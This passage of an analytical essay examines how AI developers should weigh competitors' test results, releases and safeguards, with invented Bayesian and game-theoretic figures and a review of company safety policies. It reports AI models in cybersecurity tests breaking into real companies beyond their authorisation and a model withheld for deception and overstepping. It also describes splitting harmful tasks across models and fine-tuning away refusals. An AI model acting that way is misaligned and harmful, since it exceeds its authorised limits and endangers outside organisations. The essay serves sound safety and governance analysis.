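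If the competitor instead ran the test three times and published only the best result, a dangerous model would have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of passing at least once. The table shows how this and other ways of reporting affect the estimate. The rows on silence assume that the competitor publishes passes and hides failures.

| What the reader sees | Chance if harmless | Chance if dangerous | Probability that the model is harmless |
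|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, which the competitor had promised to report either way | 95% | 30% | 0.88 |
| One pass, the best of three independent tries | Over 99.9% | 66% | 0.78 |
| Two independent passes | 90% | 9% | 0.96 |
| Two passes from tests that share every error | 95% | 30% | 0.88 |
| Silence from a competitor that certainly ran the test | 5% | 70% | 0.14 |
| Silence from a competitor that runs the test half the time | 52.5% | 85% | 0.59 |

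In a system card, a pass chosen as the best of three tries looks the same as a pass from a single try. If the competitor had published all three results, one pass and two failures would have lowered the probability that the model is harmless to about 0.04, while three passes would have raised it to about 0.99. Readers therefore need to know the number of tries as well as the result.

The rows on silence quantify Dye's point. When the reader is sure that the competitor ran the test, silence is as strong a sign of danger as a published failure. If there is only a 50% chance that the competitor ran it, the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous when the competitor stays silent.

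The most important input is the rate at which dangerous models pass, which is 30% here. If the testers put in little effort and dangerous models pass 60% of the time, an honest pass gives a probability of only 0.79, about the same as a selected pass from the better test. Few developers publish an estimate of this rate, though they could get one by training a model to have the dangerous ability and checking how often the test misses it.

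Even the best row in the table is well below the 99.9% certainty that the developer in the earlier example needed to skip its own test. With these figures, the developer would need six independent passes to reach 99.9%, all on its own model.

### Shared errors in Irregular's tests

The two-pass calculation depends on whether the tests are independent. A series of incidents in 2026 showed how easily several companies' tests can share a fault.

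On 5 August, Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, the contractor running the test, had accidentally given the model internet access (Pardesi and Dey, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular said the cause was exactly the same as in incidents Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during Irregular's tests. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. It guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Irregular confirmed that the same security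 issues had led to the incidents at the other developers, including OpenAI.

Before July, four leading developers used Irregular's tests. Their use was closer to one piece of evidence that the tests were safely isolated than to four, because they all relied on the same contractor. The developers' own checks added little. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the fault until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

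A fault like this could also distort the scores. In four of its runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company of the same name. It extracted login details and got into a database. A grader that checked only whether Claude had found the hidden information in the simulation would count those runs as failures, making Claude look less capable than it was. The same mistake in Gemini's results would make both models look safer, and a reader who treated the scores as independent would be too confident in each.

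Most pairs of tests share some errors but not all. If the second test repeats the first result half the time and is otherwise independent, two passes raise the probability of harmlessness to 0.92, compared with 0.88 for tests that share every error and 0.96 for independent tests.

AISI's tests that summer also went wrong, for a partly different reason. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports 19 cases in which models went beyond what AISI had authorised, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. Because the two testers' problems had partly different causes, one pass each from AISI and Irregular would be better evidence than two from Irregular alone. But their instructions had a similar gap. AISI's did not explain how the models could use the internet, and the prompt in Anthropic's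 runs at Irregular did not limit where to look for the hidden information.

Before counting a second passing result as further evidence, a reader needs to know who built the test environment, who wrote the tasks and how the grader worked. An outside check adds most when the assessor has replaced the part most likely to be wrong. A pass reported by a second company adds little if both companies used the same contractor and software.

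These incidents also show that a reader can infer little from a company's silence. Irregular notified the affected developers in late July, according to Sabin. Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that Irregular would not say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. It may have owed its clients confidentiality. Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported the incidents in September. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Google said the behaviour didn't require disclosure because safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model.

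Anyone who concluded in August that Google was unaffected would therefore have been wrong. Outsiders could not know whether Google had anything to disclose, which is the situation Dye describes.

Irregular's own account of the incidents did not help much. It gave no total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that an outside reader could not disprove anything in it. By contrast, AISI named the models, counted the incidents and gave times for its detections. Reuters reports that in September OpenAI published a framework under which it would lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI does so, its silence will be more reassuring than that of a company that discloses only what it thinks it must.

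### When developers follow each other

A release is harder to interpret than a test result, because outsiders see the decision but may not see the reasons for it. The developer may have strong evidence that the model is harmless, or may trust its safeguards to contain a dangerous one. It may also need the revenue. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. A company with that view could sensibly release a model that a more cautious company would withhold, even if they agreed about what the model could do.

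A developer may also release a model because others have released similar ones. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that sensible people who can see what others did, but not what they knew, may start to copy them and ignore their own evidence. This can mislead the whole group. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called the result an information cascade.

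For example, suppose five developers decide one after another whether to release a model with a certain level of hacking ability. Before any testing, such a release is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each developer runs private tests that give the right answer 70% of the time, and can see the earlier decisions but not the test results behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a developer follows its own result. These figures are also invented.

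The first developer gets a good result and releases, and so does the second. The third gets a bad result, but it can infer that the first two got good ones. Two good results outweigh one bad one, so it releases too. The fourth learns nothing from the third's decision, because the third would have released whatever its own result was. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also releases, as does the fifth.

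The five releases reflect the evidence of only two tests, which justifies being about 84% sure that such a model is safe. An observer who treated the releases as five independent judgments would be about 99% sure. If the model is unsafe, there is a 9% chance that the first two tests are both wrong, in which case all five developers release it. Two early refusals could likewise stop everyone from releasing a safe model.

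Real developers know far more about their own models than this example allows, so they have less reason to copy, but a competitor's release can still influence them. Under its framework, OpenAI takes other companies' models into account, so its later releases may partly reflect earlier ones elsewhere. Anthropic's release of Fable 5, which it justified by its own tests, is better evidence than a launch whose only stated reason is that similar models are already on sale.

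Cascades are also fragile because the later decisions add no evidence, so one convincing public result can overturn them all. If the third developer published its bad test result as well as its decision, the fourth could take that result into account.

### One release and four refusals

The first developer to release a new kind of model may have gone first because it underestimated the danger most. This possibility makes its decision less informative than one would expect from a developer that had nobody to copy. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts whenever its most optimistic member thinks it should, even if every member means well.

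Suppose five developers have models of similar ability and independently judge whether such a model is safe to release. If it is unsafe, each developer has a 10% chance of approving it anyway. The chance that at least one approves it is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, it would be about 65%.

The value of an approval therefore depends on how the reader heard about it. If the reader chose one developer in advance and asked for its decision, approval is nine times as likely for a safe release as for an unsafe one. This likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability that the release is safe from a prior of 0.70 to about 0.95. If the reader knows only that at least one of the five approved, the likelihood ratio is about 1 / 0.41, or 2.4, and the probability rises only to 0.85. News reports are closer to the second case, because the press covers a launch whichever company it comes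 from.

The decisions of the other four can matter more than the approval. If all four could have released but judged it unsafe, each refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. Together with the single approval, the four refusals give a ratio of 1/729, which lowers the probability that the release is safe from 0.70 to about 0.003. A reader who heard only about the launch would have raised their estimate instead.

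That calculation overstates how informative refusals are, since companies hold models back for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as a lack of computing power or a wish to avoid competing with their own products. If each developer would decline half the time for such reasons, the four refusals almost exactly cancel out the one approval, and the probability stays at about 0.70.

A company that hasn't finished its model shouldn't be counted as refusing to release it. The reader also needs to know what worried each company. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its deception and overstepping, but that doesn't show that another company's model behaves badly. Anthropic paused general releases until its misuse classifiers improved. If Google then released an equally able model with classifiers similar to those that led Anthropic to pause, the pause would be direct evidence against Google's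 release.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that when any member of a group can act alone, each should give some weight to the group's view instead of relying only on their own judgment. But if every developer defers to the others, their private evidence stays hidden, as in an information cascade. Developers can avoid both problems by exchanging test results before they decide. A release deserves more weight if the developer had first seen the evidence of those that declined to release.

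### Months without visible harm

If a competitor's model has been on sale for six months without a reported disaster, that is good evidence that it lacks common faults, because many users would quickly run into a model that often flatters them or invents facts. It is much weaker evidence about rare and severe harms.

Suppose a dangerous model would cause one major attack every ten years on average. It would have about a 95% chance of causing none in any six-month period. A harmless model would never cause one, so six months without an attack is very weak evidence that a model is harmless. If the prior probability that it is harmless is 0.70, those six months raise it to only 0.71. Even if a dangerous model would cause one major attack a year on average, the probability would rise to only 0.79.

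These figures assume that everyone would notice an attack. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, it found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found it only in July. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

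The attacks went unnoticed for months, even though they used basic techniques and Anthropic had complete records of these runs. After a release, a developer often has less evidence. Under zero data retention, it has no record of customers' requests, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which model.

The conditions of the release also matter. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders and software providers, so little misuse during that period would be weak evidence of what criminals might do with it. Similarly, if few people misuse a public model with strong filters, the filters may be the reason, and a competitor can't assume that an equally able model with weaker filters would be misused as rarely.

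## Lowering one's own safeguards because a competitor's are weaker

The argument that a competitor's weaker safeguards justify lowering one's own has four steps:

1. A competitor's model has the dangerous ability.
2. The competitor protects that model less well.
3. People who mean harm will use the competitor's model if this one refuses them.
4. The developer's stricter safeguards therefore prevent little harm, though they still cost money and frustrate honest customers.

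The developer concludes that it may relax its safeguards, because the marginal risk of doing so is small even if the total risk from everyone's models is large. If steps 1 to 3 are all true, this is a good argument, since a filter protects nobody when the attackers it blocks all switch to another company's model. But a developer can seldom be sure of the facts about a competitor's model, and the argument weakens quickly if some attackers would not switch.

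### What the companies' policies allow

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviewed the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred to this kind of comparison, some openly and some by implication:

| Company and date of policy | What the company compares | What may follow |
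|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether another developer has a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Whether another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Whether public models with weaker security are about as capable | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended level of security |
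| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a catastrophe would happen without this particular model | The model may not count as critical |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | How much the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models | Microsoft may assign a lower capability level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Whether the model adds materially to public research and existing tools | The model may not reach the threshold |

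OpenAI and Anthropic set conditions on lowering their safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the competitor's conduct and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the part its own models pose, and to press the US government for regulation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it also promised to remain more conservative than the other developer.

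These two clauses are exceptions to a rule, so outsiders have some chance of noticing when a company uses one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon instead compare a new model with competitors' released models when they decide whether it is dangerous. If a competitor has already released something similar, the new model may never reach the danger threshold, and the company has no safeguards to lower and nothing to announce.

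Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. Read literally, Meta's definition would make neither model critical, because attackers could cause the same disaster with the other one. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Google DeepMind had already narrowed its position by the time of GovAI's brief. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still argued that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company uses them.

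OpenAI's exception appears to still be in force, because OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework, which contains it, as still the foundation of its approach. There is no exception for a competitor's conduct in the company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document of May 2026. Under that framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards. It is unclear what would happen if the Preparedness Framework allowed a reduction in safeguards that left a model's risk above the newer framework's acceptable level.

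In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows the company still using the framework's levels on 5 November. The changes OpenAI announced in August all strengthened its safeguards.

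### Anthropic's policy since version 3.0

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Then in February 2026 it reorganised the whole policy. Its main reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer.

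Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it plans to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now. Under the policy, a competitor's weak filters would therefore not justify weakening those protections. For models that could replace its entire research staff, Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it can't guarantee the result by itself.

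If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and cites marginal risk as part of its reason for going ahead, it must explain in its regular risk report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits it sees in continuing and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

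The exception has in effect become part of the policy's design, although *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions already warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The new approval procedure is an improvement, because managers under commercial pressure shouldn't be the only people who decide that a competitor's weaker safeguards justify lowering their own.

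Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. The word "unavoidably" matters because a competitor's weak safeguards may well be avoidable. Anthropic could report the weakness to the competitor or to a regulator, and the competitor might fix it. A developer should try reporting a weakness before treating it as permanent.

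### Is the competitor's model dangerous and poorly protected?

According to Williams and colleagues, a developer has to determine three things before relaxing its own safeguards: that the competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that the change would not meaningfully raise the total risk. None of the companies' frameworks explains how to check these conditions.

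A developer can make the mistake of overestimating what a competitor's model can do. If Google relaxed its safeguards because it wrongly believed that a competitor's model could guide a novice through making a weapon, Google's model might be the first to provide that help.

Precautionary labels can also mislead. If a company adds safeguards only because it can't rule out that its model has a dangerous ability, those safeguards aren't evidence that attackers already have access to that ability. Another developer would be careless to relax its own safeguards on this basis.

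The developer can also underestimate how well the competitor protects its model. For example, CNA reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers, so the main protection is the choice of who can use it. OpenAI said the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, including 588 previously unknown ones. Someone who saw only a transcript of this work might miss the access restriction and conclude that OpenAI had abandoned its filters.

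Account bans, alerts and human investigations may also not be visible in a single conversation. A successful jailbreak proves that somebody can get past the competitor's filters, but the developer should try equally hard to break its own filters before calling the competitor's weaker.

Williams and colleagues say that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. AI Lab Watch also criticizes OpenAI's framework for leaving it very unclear how much assurance would suffice for safeguards against misuse. Without a clear standard, a developer can't easily show that a competitor's safeguards fall short of its own. It could also relax its safeguards and still claim to meet the original requirement, without using the exception.

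### Would attackers switch?

Even if the developer has the facts right, the level of misuse stays the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three:

- **Awareness.** Attackers must know that the competitor's model will help them. Many people know only the most famous chatbots, and might give up if one of those refused.
- **Easy switching.** They must be able to use the competitor's model without much trouble. An open-weight model may need expensive hardware and some technical skill.
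- **No gain from combining models.** Having two poorly protected models must not be more useful to them than having one.

They consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely to hold. *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed how an attacker can split a task between two models, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

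An invented example shows how much it matters whether people can easily switch models. A hundred people want to use AI for a serious attack. All of them can use the developer's model, and 40 can also use a lax competitor's equally capable model. Each person has a 2% chance of success with a model that lacks safeguards and a 0.2% chance with one that has them.

If the developer keeps its safeguards, the 40 people with access to the lax model account for 0.8 expected successes (40 × 0.02) and the other 60 for 0.12 (60 × 0.002), a total of 0.92. If the developer also removes its safeguards, all 100 have a 2% chance of success and the total rises to 2.0.

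| Situation | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Both companies have strict safeguards | 0.20 |
| The competitor is lax, and 40 people can use its model | 0.92 |
| As above, but the developer loosens its safeguards to allow a 1% chance of success | 1.40 |
| Both companies are lax | 2.00 |
| Only the competitor is lax, but all 100 people can use its model | 2.00 |

The competitor's lax release added 0.72 expected attacks. If the developer used that release to justify lowering its own safeguards, it would add another 1.08 and so do more harm than the competitor did.

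If all 100 people could switch, the total would be 2.0 whether or not the developer relaxed its safeguards. But the argument holds only if nearly everyone can switch. At least 95 of the 100 would need access to the competitor's model for the developer's change to raise the total by no more than 5%. And if having two unprotected models raised each person's chance of success from 2% to 3%, the total would rise from 2.0 to 3.0 even if everyone could switch.

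Relaxing safeguards would increase the risk more if the developer had overestimated the competitor's model. If that laxer model gave each of its 40 users only a 0.5% chance of success, the expected number of successes across both models would originally be 0.32. Relaxing the safeguards on the developer's own, more capable model would raise that number to 2.0, more than six times as many.

### Accidents and loss of control

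Users don't seek out accidental harm, so if a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who asks about chest pain, it makes no sense to argue that the person would otherwise have found equally bad advice at a competitor. The amount of such harm depends on how many people use models without adequate safeguards. Williams and colleagues' examples of risks that grow with the number of users are poor health advice, help with suicide and "AI psychosis", in which chatbot use harms a person's mental health.

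Suppose a developer has 50 million users, and its safeguards prevent one serious injury a year for every 100,000 of them (these figures are also invented). The safeguards prevent 500 injuries a year, however lax the developer's competitors are. Strict safeguards might drive some users to those competitors. If a tenth of them left for a model without the safeguards, 50 of those injuries would no longer be prevented each year, but the developer would still prevent the other 450.

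Each poorly protected model also makes loss of control more likely. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of causing it. If the risks are independent, a second such model would raise the probability to 1.99% (1 − 0.99²), and ten would raise it to about 9.6%. Models that escaped might also exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour.

The two models' risks may not be independent, because companies train their models in similar ways. If both models had the same hidden flaw, they might fail together, and the second would add less to the total risk. But then the competitor's problems would be a warning about the developer's own model and a reason to strengthen its safeguards.

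A second model also adds proportionally less risk when each model is extremely dangerous. If each independently had an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second would raise the probability from 80% to 96%, an increase of only a fifth. A developer could describe that as a modest marginal risk, even though both probabilities are unacceptable.

Some of the recent safeguards that take the most computing power or time are meant to control the developer's own models. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. In August 2026, the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its research environments. OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to want monitoring to use less computing power and pauses to be shorter. But a competitor's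 failure to monitor its agents would not make OpenAI's agents less likely to break into another company's systems.

### A baseline that moves

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline. A company can compare its model with the technology available at a fixed date, or with the most dangerous models available now. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

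OpenAI uses both a fixed baseline and a comparison with current competitors. Its High threshold in biology has a 2021 baseline, so a competitor's release can't stop an OpenAI model from reaching it. The release can, however, reduce the safeguards OpenAI then requires. Anthropic's policy also combines the two. Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons is set relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but its decision to go ahead with a model can take current competitors into account.

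The Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons for using a current baseline. Threats change over time, partly because of factors unrelated to AI. A company that held itself to an old standard could also fall behind competitors that didn't, and might not be able to keep to that standard without industry-wide rules. But the Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one.

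If companies release ten models in turn, and each raises the risk of a major attack by 5% over the previous level, the total increase is about 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. Every company can still truthfully say that its model added only 5%, although a single release that raised the risk by 63% would cause alarm. If the companies agreed to keep the risk no more than 20% above its starting level, they would have to stop after the third release, because the fourth would bring the total increase to about 22%.

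The decline can also be sudden. If one company drops its safeguards and the others respond by lowering theirs, the least responsible company sets the standard for the whole industry. Other industries that use relative standards try to prevent this. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as good as the existing state of the art. This baseline also moves, but it is based on good current practice, so safety should improve over time. Williams and colleagues note that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

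Publishing both comparisons would make creep easier to see, because readers could see total risk rising. Anthropic has committed to assessing, in its risk reports, the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledging when that risk is significant even if its marginal contribution is small. The paper on baselines also recommends that developers prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable, which no developer can do alone.

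### The case for relaxing safeguards

Strict safeguards can make people less safe, especially in cybersecurity. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. If every serious attacker already had an equally good model, filters that blocked such work would mostly hinder defenders.

OpenAI dealt with this by giving only vetted customers access to the model. Other developers can do the same for security researchers or biologists. Vetting is slow and will exclude some honest people, such as independent researchers without an employer to vouch for them. It still meets much of the legitimate demand at a lower risk than loosening the filters for everyone.

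Anthropic's broader defence is that a careful developer may do more harm than good by stopping while others continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. This is a serious argument for continuing to develop AI, but a much weaker one for removing a particular safeguard. To justify removing it, the developer would have to show that the safeguard loses it enough business to make it fall behind. Strong safeguards can also attract customers and staff, and prepare a company for stricter laws.

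Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's exception drew criticism when it appeared in April 2025. The exception's conditions rule out the crudest form of the argument, in which a company copies whatever its worst competitor does, but they are less protective than they may seem.

A developer that keeps its promise to remain more protective than the competitor can still increase harm by loosening its safeguards. In the example of the 100 attackers, a developer that loosened its safeguards to allow a 1% chance of success would still be twice as protective as the lax competitor, but expected attacks would rise from 0.92 to 1.40, or by about half.

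The promise to stay more protective than a competitor also allows one company's weak safeguards to lower everyone else's. If four developers' filters each stop 90% of attempted attacks, and one developer weakens its filters until they stop only 40%, the other three could drop to 41% and still be more protective than the fourth. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to rely on its separate condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully rise, which is the hardest condition to check.

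When a developer decides to lower its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, saying so publicly is valuable, since it lets outsiders challenge the decision. But attackers can also learn from the announcement that the competitor's model is dangerous and poorly protected, which makes them more likely to use it. The developer could reduce this problem by first giving the evidence to the competitor and a government institute, then publishing the decision without the technical details. If the competitor fixed the weakness in the meantime, the developer would no longer have a reason to relax its own safeguards.

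### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models

The argument is strongest when the competitor's model has open weights. Anyone can download such a model, remove its refusals and test it, so the developer doesn't have to guess at its abilities from a system card. The competitor also can't take back downloaded copies. Open weights make Google DeepMind's clause on security easier to defend than a clause on misuse filters, because a thief has little reason to steal weights that are no better than the ones available for free. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to permit comparisons with open models for security, but it is less clear whether developers may use competitors as a baseline for other safeguards.

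OpenAI measured such a baseline before releasing its open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Anyone with the weights could train the models to stop refusing harmful requests, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They called this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

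For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with those of other companies' open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3.

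The maliciously trained gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with the other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

The study is a much better basis for a claim about marginal risk than an impression of a competitor's filters, because OpenAI tested the most dangerous version of its model that it could produce. A fair comparison also requires putting the same effort into the competitor's model. If a developer fine-tunes only its own model, it will probably overstate how much its release adds to the danger, which is the safer mistake. If it puts more effort into the competitor's model, it could make its own release look harmless.

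OpenAI also had evidence that didn't depend on its competitors. Its own maliciously trained model was weaker than o3, so OpenAI could argue that the model was below the High threshold. If the model had been above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to argue that models almost as dangerous already existed and that one more would make little difference.

Since then, frontier models have become much more capable. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical in cybersecurity and later gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating. An open-weight model close to OpenAI's current best would fail the absolute part of the 2025 argument. Its developer also could not reuse the 2025 results as a baseline, because it would have to test the open models available at the time.

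### Liability for lowered safeguards

A developer that relaxes its safeguards may also be more exposed to lawsuits. Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis, but they think the case against a company could be particularly strong if it weakened its protection against a risk it had already recognised because of a competitor, because the company could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the harm.

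The company might reply that the attacker would have succeeded anyway with the competitor's model. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and the company would be trying to use that test. Williams and colleagues compare this reply to a case in which a worker works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine. Some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm that all of them helped to cause.

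The comparison fits best when several models contribute to the same injury, such as when someone uses them all to make fake intimate images of one person. It fits less well when an attacker used only one model. The developer would then have to persuade the court that the attacker knew of the competitor's model, could have used it, and would have done as much damage with it. The developer needed to establish these same facts before it relaxed its safeguards, and the victim's lawyers would have strong reason to challenge them.

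Liability could discourage developers from relaxing safeguards, but it could also encourage them to do it without saying so. Under OpenAI's conditions, the company must announce that it knows of a dangerous ability and is reducing its safeguards, and a victim could use that announcement in court. A developer might therefore prefer to change its filters without mentioning a competitor. That has risks too, since California's suit against OpenAI already claims that the company's promises about safety were deceptive. Regulators could make concealment less attractive by requiring developers to report any substantial reduction in safeguards, whatever the reason.

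## Counting on a competitor to hold back

A developer may want to delay a release but fear that its competitors won't. If OpenAI held back a model that was good at hacking and Google released an equally good one a week later, the delay would set attackers back by a week, and OpenAI would lose customers. A delay like this is worth much more if others delay too, so the developer has to predict whether they will.

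Some delays don't require predicting what competitors will do. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults in the model itself, which didn't depend on what Google was selling. A developer should hold back a faulty model whatever its competitors do. Predictions about competitors matter when the danger comes from an ability that several companies are about to sell, or from the speed of the whole industry.

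### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each have a new model ready, and each must choose before learning the other's choice. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the other faces the same payoffs. The numbers are invented and combine profit with the value the developer puts on avoiding harm.

| | Competitor holds | Competitor releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds | 4 | 0 |
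| Developer releases | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the competitor holds. Holding is worth 4*p* on average, because the developer gets nothing if the competitor releases. Releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which is when *p* is at least two thirds.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both developers would rather wait, but if each is only 60% sure that the other will wait, both release. If a credible statement raised their confidence to 70%, both would wait.

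If the lone releaser's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because customers sign long contracts with whoever launches first, releasing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is greater than the 4*p* from holding for every possible *p*, so the developer does better by releasing even if it is certain that the competitor will hold. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't help, because each side gains most by breaking its promise while the other keeps it.

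A developer therefore has to estimate how likely the competitor is to hold back and what it would gain by releasing alone. It should also consider what it would lose by holding back alone. If holding back alone were worth 2 instead of 0 in the first game, because the developer's customers were loyal or because it had prevented some harm by itself, it should hold back whatever the competitor did.

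More competitors make joint restraint less likely. If a developer has four competitors and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four hold back is about 66%, just under the two thirds the developer needs.

### What checks and penalties change

Suppose each developer can spot the other's preparations for a release half of the time, early enough to launch alongside it. A developer that plans to hold while its competitor releases gets 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1. A developer that tries to release alone is joined by its competitor half of the time, so its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5 in the first game and from 5 to 3.5 in the second.

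A penalty works differently. Suppose a contract or a law takes 3 from any developer that releases while the other holds. The next table gives the smallest *p* at which holding pays in each game:

| Arrangement | Lone releaser gets 3 | Lone releaser gets 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks or penalties | 67% | Never pays |
| Each spots the other half the time and matches it | 40% | 67% |
| Penalty of 3, always imposed | 33% | 50% |
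| Penalty of 3, imposed half the time | 44% | 80% |

Early checks protect the developer that holds back and reduce what the other can gain by cheating. A penalty only reduces that gain, and the developer that kept its word still ends up with 0. A penalty also depends on someone proving the breach, so it deters much less when detection is poor.

Releases are the easiest to check because they are public, though usually only once they have happened. Training is much harder to observe from outside. Delaying training also leaves a developer less able to respond to a competitor's release than withholding a finished model would, since it could launch a finished model within days.

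### A race in which information increases the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which better information about competitors can make a disaster more likely. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

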